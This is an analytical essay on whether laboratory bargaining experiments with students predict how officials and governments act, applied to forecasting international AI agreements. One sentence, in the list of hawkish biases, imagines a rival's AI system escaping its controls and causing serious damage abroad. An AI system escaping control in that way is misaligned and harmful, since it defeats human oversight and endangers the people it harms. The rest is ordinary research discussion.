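This argument has to deal with aggregation, which the argument from general principles can mostly avoid. Ross Gildea argues in *Psychology and aggregation in International Relations* that scholars have exaggerated the difficulty, and that their preoccupation with it may hold back work that joins psychology to politics. This seems right as advice about research. Researchers can ask whether a particular bias affected a particular decision without a complete theory of how a government combines its officials' views. But a forecaster still needs to know the decision rule, as the example of the five officials showed.

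Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe a practical compromise called "boxes within boxes". The analyst models one level of politics, such as a leader's inner circle, and uses the result as an input to the next, such as ratification by a legislature. Only the levels that seem to matter for the outcome need close study. For a secret breach of an AI limit, those might include only a leader and a few security officials, so individual psychology would have a fairly direct effect. Signing the treaty in public would involve more levels.

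Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that institutions can correct individual biases, which can make policy more rational than any of the individuals involved. If so, experiments on individuals would overstate the errors governments make, including errors that help cooperation. For example, a leader inclined to trust a rival out of decency might have a ministry whose job is to point out how the rival could cheat.

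Competition over AI meets only some of the conditions under which Davis would assume that states act rationally. He adds that psychological assumptions suit isolated interactions, whereas the major powers deal with each other constantly. Which assumption fits better could also change over time, since officials' attitudes probably influence early talks on reporting accidents more than they would influence a decision made when one side seemed months away from a decisive lead.

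Davis also warns against adding psychology to a rational model each time it fails, because there are so many known biases that one of them will fit almost any decision after the fact. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could explain why George W. Bush was reluctant to withdraw from a failing war in Iraq, but his reluctance alone doesn't show that he was loss-averse. A leader who feared that voters would punish him for a costly failure would also have tried to recover the losses, out of self-interest. And if the voters were loss-averse, a rational president could have been responding to their psychology.

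He proposes deriving a prediction from the psychological assumption first and then looking for evidence. If prospect theory holds for leaders, threats should work less well against a state that fears decline than against one that hopes to expand. A promised reward should usually be worth more to the state that fears decline than to one already above its reference point. In AI diplomacy, a state that believes it is losing ground would then respond poorly to threats of chip sanctions and comparatively well to an offer of chips. A standard rational model treats a threat and a promise of equal value as equivalent, so the two models predict different observable behavior.

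It is hard to know which states see themselves as losing. Davis cites research by Lebow and Stein finding that both sides in international crises often considered themselves defenders of the status quo. If the same were true of an AI rivalry, each government would respond less to the other's threats than the other expected.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The argument from general principles does not depend on having elite participants. If promises raise cooperation among students, it doesn't matter whether diplomats start out more or less cooperative, as long as promises do not make them cooperate less. Hafner-Burton and colleagues defend convenience samples in the same way, arguing that a theory that applies to any decision maker can be tested on students if the experimenter assigns the treatment at random. But they concede that external validity becomes more of a problem if elites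 have very different characteristics, and much of their own research looks for such differences. An experimenter who believes that a leader's experience, patience or sense of legal duty changes policy has to consider who took part.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues connect people's willingness to share and trust with the number of states that join institutions. This inference depends on the level of that willingness, and Kessler and Vesterlund warn against relying on levels. Restating the inference as a direction, that people cooperate more than pure self-interest predicts, preserves part of it. That may well be true of officials too, but the excess may be too small to change what a government does.

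Average effects are another source of disagreement because they can hide hawks and doves who react in opposite directions. According to the argument from leaders' psychology, an election or a purge could therefore reverse the forecast without changing the experimental result. Kessler and Vesterlund would say that the original model left out an important interaction. That is true, but it also means that the direction of the average effect does not hold generally.

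### The cruxes

Believers and sceptics disagree about the following claims, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

- Laboratory directions usually survive a change of design. Researchers could run one treatment, such as an exchange of promises, in many different games and count how often its sign flips.
- Officials respond to the same treatments in the same direction as students. A difference in how often they cooperate would leave this claim standing, but a reversal would not.
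- Committees and bureaucracies preserve the direction of their members' responses. Experiments that give individuals and groups the same treatment bear on this, as do records of real deliberations.
- Leaders' traits still predict policy when their state is in serious danger. If the traits matter only in calm periods, psychology will be least useful in the tensest phase of an AI race.
- Psychological models predict something that self-interest does not, such as a stronger response to promises than to equal threats from a state that thinks it is losing ground.
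- Forecasters can identify opposing forces in advance. They could write down, before a treaty opens for signature, which laboratory effect they expect to see and what might reverse it. Sceptics would be right to remain unmoved if these forecasts did no better than forecasts based on military and economic interests alone.

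## Do officials play like students?

Researchers can test whether officials respond to an experiment as students do by giving both groups the same task. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, expect large differences. They argue that elites, the people who make or negotiate policy, have more practice making decisions, are less prone to loss aversion, and work under constraints that ordinary participants don't face. Asking ordinary people to imagine themselves in office doesn't seem to solve the problem. Dietrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Renshon and Kertzer in which members of the public took the role of a decision-maker, and the hawks became more hawkish and the doves more dovish.

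Games played by officials mostly measure levels of behavior, such as the lowest offer an official will accept. Most evidence on treatment effects comes from other kinds of experiment.

### Policy elites in the ultimatum game

In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 American policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, to play an ultimatum game over a $100 prize. Sixty-seven came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives, the State Department and the Treasury. Of the rest, 27 were senior strategists in companies and eight worked for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations. For comparison, 132 students and 1,007 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played the same game.

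Everyone played both roles. As proposers, they chose how much of the $100 to offer. As responders, they stated the lowest offer they would accept, without knowing the actual offer. If the offer met that minimum, the two split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both got nothing. According to the Supplementary Information Appendix by LeVeck and colleagues, the experimenters drew one game at random and paid only the two people in it, so each choice was worth very little on average.

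| | Students | Online workers | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offer | $39 | $43 | $43 |
| Mean minimum demand | $25 | $27 | $31 |
| Choices to wait for a larger prize, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Share who showed no strategic reasoning | 53% | 52% | 22% |

Elites offered about $4 more than students and demanded about $6 more. Their offers were no higher than those of online workers, who are older than students and closer to the general population, so only their demands set elites apart from both groups. An offer of $28 would meet the average demand of students and of online workers, but not that of elites.

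Many theorists expected the opposite, that experienced bargainers would talk about fairness and then take what they could get. The result is also hard to reconcile with the elites' other traits. A responder in this version of the game can only lose money by demanding more. Raising a demand from $10 to $30 changes the outcome only if the offer is at least $10 but less than $30, and then the responder gets nothing instead of the offer. Someone who thinks this through should demand very little. Patient people have a further reason to avoid a breakdown, because the prize is paid later and they value later money more than impatient people do.

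LeVeck and colleagues measured patience by having participants choose 20 times between $100 in 30 days and a slightly larger sum in 60 days. They measured strategic reasoning with guessing games in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the group's average. A player who expects the others to guess at random, averaging 50, picks 33, and one who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. In the combined sample of students and elites, people who were more patient or reasoned further ahead demanded less, and the estimates are in the same direction within each group.

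Elites scored higher than students on patience and strategic reasoning, so they should have demanded less. A rough calculation from the appendix's estimates suggests that each trait should have lowered their average demand by about $2. When LeVeck and colleagues adjust for both traits, the unexplained gap between the two groups' demands grows from about $6.50 to about $11.50.

LeVeck and colleagues attribute the elites' higher demands to experience. Among the elites, those with more years in their field both demanded and offered more. Either people learn to demand more over a career, or people who demand more are more likely to reach senior posts. A high demand can only lose a responder money, but where nearly everyone offers close to half, a demand of $35 rarely costs anything, so responders have little reason to give it up. LeVeck and colleagues also cite evolutionary models in which inexperienced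 proposers, unsure what others will accept, make generous offers. Responders with high demands then do well, and others copy them.

Experience is hard to separate from age because the two are strongly correlated among these elites (0.84), and adjusting for age makes the gap between elites and students disappear. LeVeck and colleagues therefore looked at the online workers, who vary in age but mostly lack experience of high-level negotiation. By the appendix's estimates, a 60-year-old elite demands about $10 more than a 40-year-old elite, whereas the same age difference adds less than $2 among online workers, so ageing alone is an unlikely explanation. Something else that comes with a long career, such as seniority or belonging to an older generation, might still be responsible, and LeVeck and colleagues do not claim to have shown that experience causes higher demands.

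Wealth is another possible explanation, because turning down $28 costs a rich person almost nothing. LeVeck and colleagues found no association between income and demands after adjusting for age. However, 62 of the 92 elites who reported an income were in the top category, $200,000 or more, and with so little variation an association would be hard to detect.

Negotiators may learn to demand more, or they may rise because they already did. The difference matters little for a forecast, since either way the senior people whom governments send to negotiate would be readier than students to walk away from lopsided terms. It matters more whether elites made high demands because of who they were or because of whom they were playing. LeVeck and colleagues varied both at once, since elites knew they were playing other elites and students knew they were playing other students.

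### Sitting politicians and their counterparts

In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) gave an ultimatum game to 1,109 sitting politicians: 237 in Belgium, 77 in Canada, 74 in Germany, 96 in Switzerland and 625 in American local, county and state government. They randomly assigned each respondent an imagined counterpart, either a citizen or a politician from the respondent's own legislature or locality, who supported either the respondent's own party or an opposing one. Respondents imagined dividing 1,000 euros, dollars or francs with this person, made one offer and stated the minimum they would accept. The averages below, out of 1,000, come from the 827 politicians for whom Sheffer and colleagues could make the party comparison.

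| Counterpart | Mean offer | Mean minimum demand |
|---|---|---|
| Politician, own party | 505 | 294 |
| Politician, opposing party | 449 | 343 |
| Citizen, own party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen, opposing party | 527 | 276 |

These politicians demanded about 32% of the money from other politicians, very close to the 31% that LeVeck and colleagues' American elites demanded from each other. They demanded only about 22% from citizens. Averaged over both kinds of counterpart, their results seem to contradict those of the American elites, because they demanded only 26%, about what ordinary people demand, and offered 54%, well above the 40–43% that earlier studies found among ordinary people.

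Changing the counterpart therefore moved politicians' demands by about 10 percentage points, more than the 6-point gap between elites and students. Some of that gap may come from whom the elites were facing. Perhaps people expect a fellow professional to know better than to make a low offer, and resent it more when one does. An experiment in which elites also played against students could separate the effect of being an elite from the effect of facing one.

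The party effect bears more directly on rivalry between states. In all five countries, politicians offered more to members of their own party and demanded less from them. The bias was about 12 points in offers and 10 in demands with citizens, but only roughly 5 points in each with other politicians. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that legislators have to work across party lines and learn to do so in the legislature. If that is right, diplomats who deal with each other regularly might also be less biased against a rival than their countries' voters are.

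The evidence that the bias is halved among colleagues is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. For offers, the bias towards citizens is an estimated 6 points larger than the bias among colleagues (95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 13 points). Neither this difference nor the one for demands is statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with a bias that almost vanishes among colleagues and with one that is as strong as the bias towards citizens.

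A smaller bias can still put a deal at risk. The average offer exceeded the average demand by 211 out of 1,000 between politicians of the same party, but by only 106 between opponents, because politicians offer opponents less and demand more from them. Two governments that distrust each other would presumably show the same pattern, though neither an opposing legislator nor a citizen is a close stand-in for an official of a rival power.

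The design also limits what we can conclude from the average offer. The money was imaginary, because paying politicians would raise ethical and sometimes legal problems, and imaginary money is easy to give away. Sheffer and colleagues cite research in which real payment made little or no difference in ultimatum games, but most of that research used ordinary participants. They also didn't have citizens play the game, so they relied on published averages for comparison. Participation was 85% in the Walloon Parliament, 10% in the Bundestag and under 4% at every level of American government, which supplied more than half of the sample. These problems affect the average offer more than the estimated party bias, because counterparts were assigned at random.

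### Negotiators who dislike being ahead

A high demand in the ultimatum game could reflect a dislike of unequal outcomes, spite, or habit. In *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010) measured dislike of unequal outcomes among people who had been involved in international climate policy. They used two simple non-strategic games so that participants' choices would not depend on guesses about what someone else would do.

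The measurement rests on a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. In it, player A, who receives x_A while B receives x_B, has the utility

U_A = x_A − α·max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β·max(x_A − x_B, 0)

where α is how much A dislikes being behind and β is how much A dislikes being ahead. The two parameters do different work. In an ultimatum game over $100, a responder who gets less than half is behind, so only α matters, and the responder accepts an offer s only if

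s ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α).

The average student demand of $25 corresponds to an α of 0.5, and the average elite demand of $31 corresponds to an α of about 0.8.

A strong enough dislike of being ahead, β, turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting on a cooperator gives A 5 and B nothing, which is worth 5 − 5β to A, while cooperating with one is worth 3. If β is above 0.4, A prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still prefers to defect on a defector. Such a dislike of being ahead would stop an official from cheating on a rival who complies, while dislike of being behind would lead the same official to reject lopsided terms.

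Dannenberg and colleagues found considerable aversion to being ahead and moderate aversion to being behind, though their 2007 working paper, *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, had described both as considerable. These results would be encouraging for compliance if officials felt the same way about their countries' positions, but the games measured how participants felt about inequality between individuals. A negotiator who would feel bad about taking more money than a colleague may feel no discomfort when their country pulls ahead, and could even welcome it. In the security utility from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a lead over the rival is a benefit in itself, which amounts to a negative β.

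Dannenberg and colleagues also compared regions of the world and found no significant differences in inequality aversion. They concluded that national interests explain more of the regional disagreement over climate policy than differences in concern about equity do. LeVeck and colleagues instead suggest that the demands for equity seen in their experiment help to explain the gridlock in climate talks. They note that, as in the ultimatum game, almost any agreement would leave nearly all countries better off than none, yet developing countries have been willing to reject agreements they consider inequitable.

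The two readings are partly compatible. If negotiators everywhere dislike unfair terms to about the same degree, that dislike could make agreement harder for all of them without explaining which side each country takes. However, governments have a selfish reason to invoke fairness, because demanding equitable terms can win them better ones. A government that cares about equity and one that is bargaining hard would say the same things, so the climate talks cannot confirm what the ultimatum game measured.

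The finding of no regional differences has another weakness, since it is good evidence that none exist only if the study would have detected them. The largest comparison of elites with the public has the same problem.

### Whether the same treatments work on both groups

Lupton (2018), in *The External Validity of College Student Subject Pools in Experimental Research*, gave students at three institutions the same survey experiment about a crisis between two states. The students' demographic backgrounds differed significantly, but their responses to the treatments were similar, except for information about a state's regime type. That exception matters for experiments on agreements between a democracy and an autocracy, because even the choice of university could affect the results.

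In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected randomized experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and a sample of the public or of students. This gave him 162 pairs of treatment effects from 26 studies. In 39 pairs (24%), the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the other group. About eight pairs would differ significantly by chance even if the two groups were identical, so he applied a correction that limits the share of false positives, which left 19 differences (11.7%). Kertzer concluded that elites and the public do not differ significantly in the size of their responses 88% of the time.

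Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the same experiments. They removed 23 pairs they considered uninformative, such as tests of whether newspaper opinion pieces influenced views on unrelated issues, where the original experimenters had expected no effect. They then combined similar treatments within each study, because many elite samples were small. Finally, they looked separately at treatments that had demonstrably changed what someone did or said.

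| Pairs of treatment effects | Number of pairs | Significant difference between elites and others, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| Without the 23 excluded pairs | 139 | 12% |
| With similar treatments combined | 90 | 23% |
| Only where the public reacted significantly | 28 | 43% |
| Only where elites reacted significantly | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows change the meaning of the first. Suppose an experimenter tells officials and students that a proposed AI treaty includes inspections, but in a paragraph that everyone skims. Neither group changes its answers, so both effects are zero, and the comparison is counted as a case in which officials responded like students, even though neither group responded at all. Guntermann and Lenz found that where neither group had reacted significantly, only 7% of the pairs differed. Such cases make up much of the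 evidence that elites and the public are alike.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether officials respond differently from the public. Suppose an experiment has 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, half of each group receives the treatment, and about half of people cooperate without it. If the treatment's true effect on officials differed from its effect on the public by 15 percentage points, which is enough to matter to a forecaster, a standard test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

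The 63% figure may also be too high. Selecting treatments that had a statistically significant effect on elites favours cases in which a small sample overstated the effect by chance. If a treatment moves nobody, about one elite sample in 20 will still show a significant effect, and when a large public sample correctly shows none, that false positive will usually count as a difference between the groups too. Guntermann and Lenz warn that 28 and 30 cases are too few for strong conclusions. Kertzer's result survived many of their checks, but they say political scientists need more experiments with treatments that have an effect before anyone can be confident that elites respond like other people.

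More importantly for a forecaster, all these percentages include cases where an effect differs in size but not in direction. So even if 63% were the true figure, it wouldn't show that student experiments usually get the direction wrong.

Some treatments may nevertheless move elites and the public in opposite directions. Guntermann and Lenz single out an experiment by Rosenzweig on candidates who support political violence. The public expected voters to punish these candidates at the polls, whereas elites, if anything, thought the violence might help them. Both groups were predicting how voters would behave, and such predictions could plausibly cause reversals in foreign policy too. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 American foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024.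 The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official with this misperception might refuse an AI agreement for fear of a backlash that would never come, and an experiment on voters would not reveal that danger.

Elites may also give more weight to some information than the public does. Dietrich and colleagues cite research by Busby and others in which American foreign policy elites responded more strongly than the public to approval by multilateral bodies. If so, student experiments would underestimate how much a United Nations endorsement would help an AI agreement.

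### What carries over in levels and in direction

Guntermann and Lenz also compared elites with other participants when neither group had received a treatment. Across the experiments, the average responses of the two groups had a correlation of about 0.87, so options that were popular with one group tended to be popular with the other. This does not show that students' rates of cooperation apply to officials, because the correlation would be perfect even if elites were 15 percentage points less willing to cooperate than students in every experiment. Some individual studies did find large gaps. For example, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz presented elites and non-elites with the same foreign policy situation, and the two groups made very different decisions.

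There is also little sign that holding office makes people more restrained in using an advantage. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. These experiments were not strategic games, but they count against the idea that officials would pass up an advantage that students would use.

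The ultimatum games support modestly raising the estimate of officials' minimum demands. When officials bargain with other officials, a little over 30% is a better guess than the mid-20s found among students. If officials' personal standards affect their government's policy, this slightly raises the chance that the government will refuse an AI agreement whose terms it regards as unequal. Proposers who know about the higher demands can adjust their offers, and the elites in LeVeck and colleagues' experiment did offer, on average, well above what other elites demanded.

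This correction applies only to refusing an agreement, and there is no equivalent figure for secretly breaking one. Someone who insists on fair terms might be less likely to cheat because they respect fairness in general, or more likely to cheat because they resent terms that have begun to look unfair. Elites' high demands in the ultimatum game are therefore not a reason for forecasters to raise their estimate of secret breaches.

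The evidence gives forecasters little reason to assume that officials and students respond to a treatment in opposite directions, but only weak support for assuming that the direction is the same. A student experiment is a reasonable starting point when both groups understand the treatment similarly, as they might a larger payoff for mutual cooperation. It is a poorer guide when the response depends on professional knowledge or beliefs about voters. It is also a poorer guide to how officials respond to a rival's type of regime, because results on that question differ even among student samples.

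### Playing for oneself and playing for a state

These experiments recruited people who make policy, but none of them was playing for a state, which is the part of their job that matters to a forecaster. LeVeck and colleagues' elites could keep whatever they won. Sheffer and colleagues told politicians that the money had nothing to do with politics or their work, and Dannenberg and colleagues measured how individuals felt about inequality.

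Dietrich and colleagues note that instructions from national capitals limit how far ambassadors can bargain. A negotiator who would personally reject anything under 31% may have orders to accept 20%, or to hold out for 50%. Personal standards matter more for the people who write the instructions, but Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often can't get access to presidents and prime ministers, and suggest studying advisers, diplomats and senior military officials instead. Even an adviser who plays exactly as a president would is choosing alone, before any group has combined its members' views.

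The evidence is also limited by nationality. The elites in LeVeck and colleagues' experiment were American, and the politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' held office in five democracies. Dannenberg and colleagues sampled more regions and found no significant differences between them, but their games had no strategic element. An agreement on advanced AI would probably need the consent of officials in at least one autocracy, and their careers depend on different people than the careers of democratic politicians do.

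Acting for others could raise or lower an official's demands. Someone who turns down $28 out of pride loses only their own money, and may feel they have no right to risk a whole country's security for the same reason. But someone who accepts poor terms for a country has to defend them at home, which nobody had to do after these experiments. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by having the same officials play once for their own money and once for money that goes to their country's treasury.

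## From individual players to governments

An official who plays for the treasury's money in a laboratory game still decides alone, which is seldom how governments decide. A limit on advanced AI would need the approval of a head of government and several ministries, and the cooperation of the agencies that had to carry it out. How much individual officials' tendencies matter depends on how the government combines their opinions into a decision, and on whether the officials share those tendencies.

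### Five officials and three ways of deciding

In a hypothetical government, five people have a say in whether to accept a computing limit agreed with a rival. The president, foreign minister and science minister are inclined to accept it, while the defence minister and head of intelligence are against it.

If the majority decides, the government signs by three votes to two. If any ministry or agency can block signing, the government refuses, because the defence minister's objection is enough.

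If the president decides after hearing advice, the decision depends on how much each adviser speaks. Suppose each official has a score from −1 (firmly against signing) to +1 (firmly in favour). The president mildly favours signing, at +0.2, while two advisers are at +1 and two are at −1. The president gives equal weight to their own view and to the advice, and weighs each adviser by how much they speak. When all four speak equally, the advice cancels out and the president signs. When the two opponents do 70% of the talking, the advice averages −0.4, the overall score falls to −0.1, and the president refuses. The president's decision changes once the opponents' share of the talking exceeds 60%.

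| How the government decides | Signing a new limit | Openly leaving a limit already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Signs | Stays |
| President after advice, all advisers speak equally | Signs | Stays |
| President after advice, the two opponents do 70% of the talking | Refuses | Leaves |
| Any ministry or agency can block a change | Refuses | Stays |

When many actors in a government can veto changes in policy, the government finds it hard both to join an agreement and to leave one. A forecaster should therefore raise the probability that it refuses to sign and lower the probability that it openly withdraws.

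A secret breach may not go through any of these procedures. If the head of intelligence controls enough chips and money to start a covert training run alone, one opponent of the agreement among five officials is enough to breach it, and the other four may never find out. If the run needs the defence ministry's budget, the science ministry's engineers and the president's signature, either ministry or the president can stop it.

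The decision rule also affects whether a treatment that works on individuals changes the decision in any one government, because the treatment must move someone whose opinion decides the outcome. Suppose a favourable inspection report persuades the defence minister to support signing. Under majority rule, the majority for signing grows from three to four and the outcome stays the same. A head of intelligence with a veto can still block the agreement. Only the president who had been listening mostly to the two opponents changes course, because one of them now supports signing.

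These rules produce different choices only when the five officials disagree, so the individual tendencies most likely to carry over to a government's decisions are the ones that nearly everybody has.

### Biases that most people share

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested three such tendencies in three large group experiments. Researchers have linked all three to hawkish choices in foreign policy, and each could lead to a different failure of an AI agreement:

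- People take more risks when they face losses, as prospect theory holds, which could tempt a trailing government into secret development.
- People are more inclined to see an act as deliberate when it hurts them more, which psychologists call the intentionality bias. If a rival's AI system escaped its controls and caused serious damage abroad, the victims might take the accident for an attack and abandon the agreement.
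- People think less of a proposal because the other side made it, which is called reactive devaluation. Officials might turn down inspection terms that they would have been happy to propose themselves.

The experimenters compared individuals with horizontal groups, whose members decided as equals, and with hierarchical groups. Groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones and slightly more prone to dissension. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, Kertzer adds that people facing losses may be even more willing to take risks when they decide together.

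The finding that groups were about as biased as individuals depends on how members influenced each other and how their groups reached decisions. In a hypothetical example, 40% of people choose a gamble when it is described in terms of gains, and 60% choose it when it is described in terms of losses, a bias of 20 percentage points. If groups of five voted without talking, a majority would choose the gamble 32% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second, a bias of 36 points. If all five had to agree before the group could gamble, the figures would be 1% and 8%, a bias of 7 points. A government that needs every ministry's consent for a risky programme could therefore show much less of the bias, even if each of its officials were as biased as anyone else.

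Results from group experiments also call for caution because each group produces only one decision, so an experiment that sorts 1,000 people into groups of five has only 200 decisions to analyse. With 100 groups seeing each description of the gamble, the margin of error on the bias would be about 14 points either way, which makes it hard to tell a bias of 20 points from one of 10.

Even so, the experiments weaken part of Powell's objection, that we can learn little from individual psychology without a theory of aggregation. Researchers gave the same tasks to individuals and groups and got much the same results. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues limit their conclusion to biases of this type, which seems right because group members already share these tendencies. The experiments don't help much with the five officials above, who disagree about what their country should do.

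Members of small online groups also had no departments that would lose money if the group chose restraint, no private information from a ministry, and no subordinates who might ignore the decision. The Harvard Gazette asked Kertzer whether a committee would have kept Russia from invading Ukraine, and he replied that group deliberation is unlikely to reduce risk-taking of that kind. This is a reasonable inference about the bias, but a real committee might have stopped the invasion for another reason, for instance because one member knew how badly prepared the army was.

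Tests of judgement also don't include an opponent who can retaliate. When there is one, groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do, according to the 130 comparisons that Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed in *Beyond the Group Mind*. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed.

### Presidents and their advisers

An experimenter can assign hawks and doves to groups at random, but can't give a group an army, make its members answer to a department or watch what their country does next. Archives record all of these, although nobody assigned the officials at random. Jost and colleagues collected records of 2,685 deliberations from 1947 to 1988, of which 791 were formal meetings of the US National Security Council and 1,894 were informal meetings. The president took part in all of them. Split by speaker, the records contain 104,504 contributions from 1,134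 people.

The researchers used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites to estimate how hawkish each person in the meetings was, meaning how far they regarded force as effective and appropriate. Inferring this from the positions officials took in the meetings would have been circular, because those positions were part of what the researchers wanted to explain. Fifteen survey questions measured hawkishness, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the answers from biographical facts such as party, education, decade of birth, and military or diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the people in the meetings, adjusting for the fact that the two American parties swapped positions on foreign policy during the period.

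The scores run from 0 to 1. For a 1954 meeting, the model scores Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at 0.72 and Vice President Richard Nixon at 0.42. These are educated guesses, and two officials with identical careers get the same score even if their beliefs differed. The score might also reflect the job rather than the person, since serving military officers tend to score high. Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis without current affiliation and got the same results.

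The meetings involved real consultation. In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions asked others for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings contained some form of debate. Advisers also mostly argued in line with their dispositions. In another sample, officials at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th.

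The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. With other conditions held constant, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 at the most dovish average to 0.42 at the most hawkish.

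That tripling compares two extremes, and changes of personnel are usually smaller. If someone with Nixon's score replaced an adviser as hawkish as Radford who did a fifth of the advisers' talking, the average would fall by about 0.06. By the researchers' estimates, a fall of that size goes with about 17% fewer conflictual decisions. This is a noticeable change, but it is far too small to support a forecast that a single new defence minister would turn a government from racing to restraint.

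Presidents' own hawkishness had no systematic relationship with their decisions. The expected number of conflictual decisions was 0.26 for the most dovish president and 0.28 for the most hawkish. With only eight presidents in the data, this is weak evidence that leaders' dispositions don't matter, but it does count against forecasting from a leader's temperament alone.

The obvious alternative explanation is that presidents who already want a confrontation surround themselves with hawks. Jost and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains everything:

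- Hawkishness varied much more within administrations than between them. Differences between administrations account for only about 4% to 18% of the variation.
- The result holds in comparisons within the same administration, and after adjusting for what was on the agenda.
- They also set the meetings aside and looked at 501 months of American foreign policy. The United States entered more militarised disputes, meaning confrontations involving the threat, display or use of force, when the council's senior members were more hawkish.

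This does not fully remove the problem, because a president who expects trouble in a year can appoint a hawkish defence secretary now, and the president's plan would then explain both the appointment and the later dispute. Still, the monthly analysis links the advisers' dispositions to what the state did, which no laboratory experiment can do.

The association with advisers' hawkishness remained significant during international crises, although Waltz's argument about competition would suggest that personal traits stop mattering when the stakes are high. Experienced presidents did not seem harder to sway either. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) examined how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions about war. Jost and colleagues tested whether gaps in experience changed the influence of hawkish advisers and found no significant difference.

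These results come only from the United States, and Eisenhower, who relied heavily on formal meetings, made 417 of the 950 decisions. MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026) describes newer work by Kertzer on nearly 700,000 pages of records, but those records also come from the US National Security Council. Jost and colleagues warn that their model may fit authoritarian governments less well, particularly those in which a leader can punish dissent arbitrarily, because advisers there may be afraid to speak openly. The model may also tell us little about systems that keep advisers away from the leader, as they say China's did in Deng Xiaoping's early years. For an AI agreement between the United States and an autocracy, the evidence therefore supports forecasts of American behavior much better than forecasts of the autocracy's.

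The officials in these records never played a laboratory game, so nobody knows whether the ones who pressed for conflict would have defected in a prisoner's dilemma. A conflictual decision, such as moving troops or speeding up weapons tests, also differs from breaking an agreement.

### Departments and the messages they send

Students of bureaucratic politics explain officials' advice by where they work. On this view, a defence minister argues for weapons because the ministry builds and operates them, and a successor with a different temperament would soon argue the same. Jost and colleagues reject the idea that role alone explains advice, pointing out that some secretaries of state were far more hawkish than others. But in their data, with dispositions held constant, each additional participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14% more conflictual decisions, and each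 one from an intelligence agency with about 38% more. Participants from the State Department made no clear difference. Defense and intelligence officials may have pushed for those decisions, or presidents may have called in more of them when a threat was already serious.

In a later chapter, *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) argue that ideological dispositions, organisational affiliations and social environments all shape the policies advisers promote, and that leaders design decision-making processes to regulate advisers' influence. For an AI agreement, the affiliations could be decisive. An intelligence agency that would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors has a reason to object that doesn't depend on anyone's bias, and an experiment with students or online workers includes no such agency. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International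 Politics*, reduces the ways bureaucrats gain influence to two dimensions: how centralised decisions are, and what criteria leaders use to select people. Outsiders can often learn something about both, so these dimensions are more useful in a forecast than guesses about each official's private views.

Governments also communicate through bureaucracies. In the laboratory, a player types a promise and the other player reads those exact words, but a government's assurance passes through ministries, embassies and spokespeople, some of whom may dislike it. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, use India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965 to illustrate how the sender's institutions can degrade communication.

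The damage can change the outcome. In the stag hunt with the higher temptation of 4.5, a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and a rival sends a reassuring message 90% of the time if it is holding back and 30% of the time if it is racing. A reassuring message then raises the government's confidence to 75%, and it holds back. If the rival's bureaucracy reverses the meaning of a quarter of all messages, a reassuring message raises the government's confidence only to about 64%, and it races. So even if promises reliably raise cooperation among individuals, the effect will be smaller between governments whose officials contradict one another, which makes inspection reports that don't pass through the rival's ministries more valuable.

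### What carries over from officials to governments

The three hawkish biases are the most likely to carry over from individual players to governments. Groups showed them with or without a hierarchy, and they push members of a government in the same direction. A forecaster can reasonably expect officials to undervalue a rival's proposal, even after a long meeting about it, and to undervalue a mediator's proposal less. The size of the bias is harder to predict because it depends on how many people have to agree.

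Hawkish and dovish dispositions also seem to influence decisions in the American system, where presidents ask for advice and advisers give it fairly freely. The balance of views in the discussion matters more there than the average person's tendency. If a threat pushes hawks and doves in opposite directions, a forecaster needs to know which group talks more.

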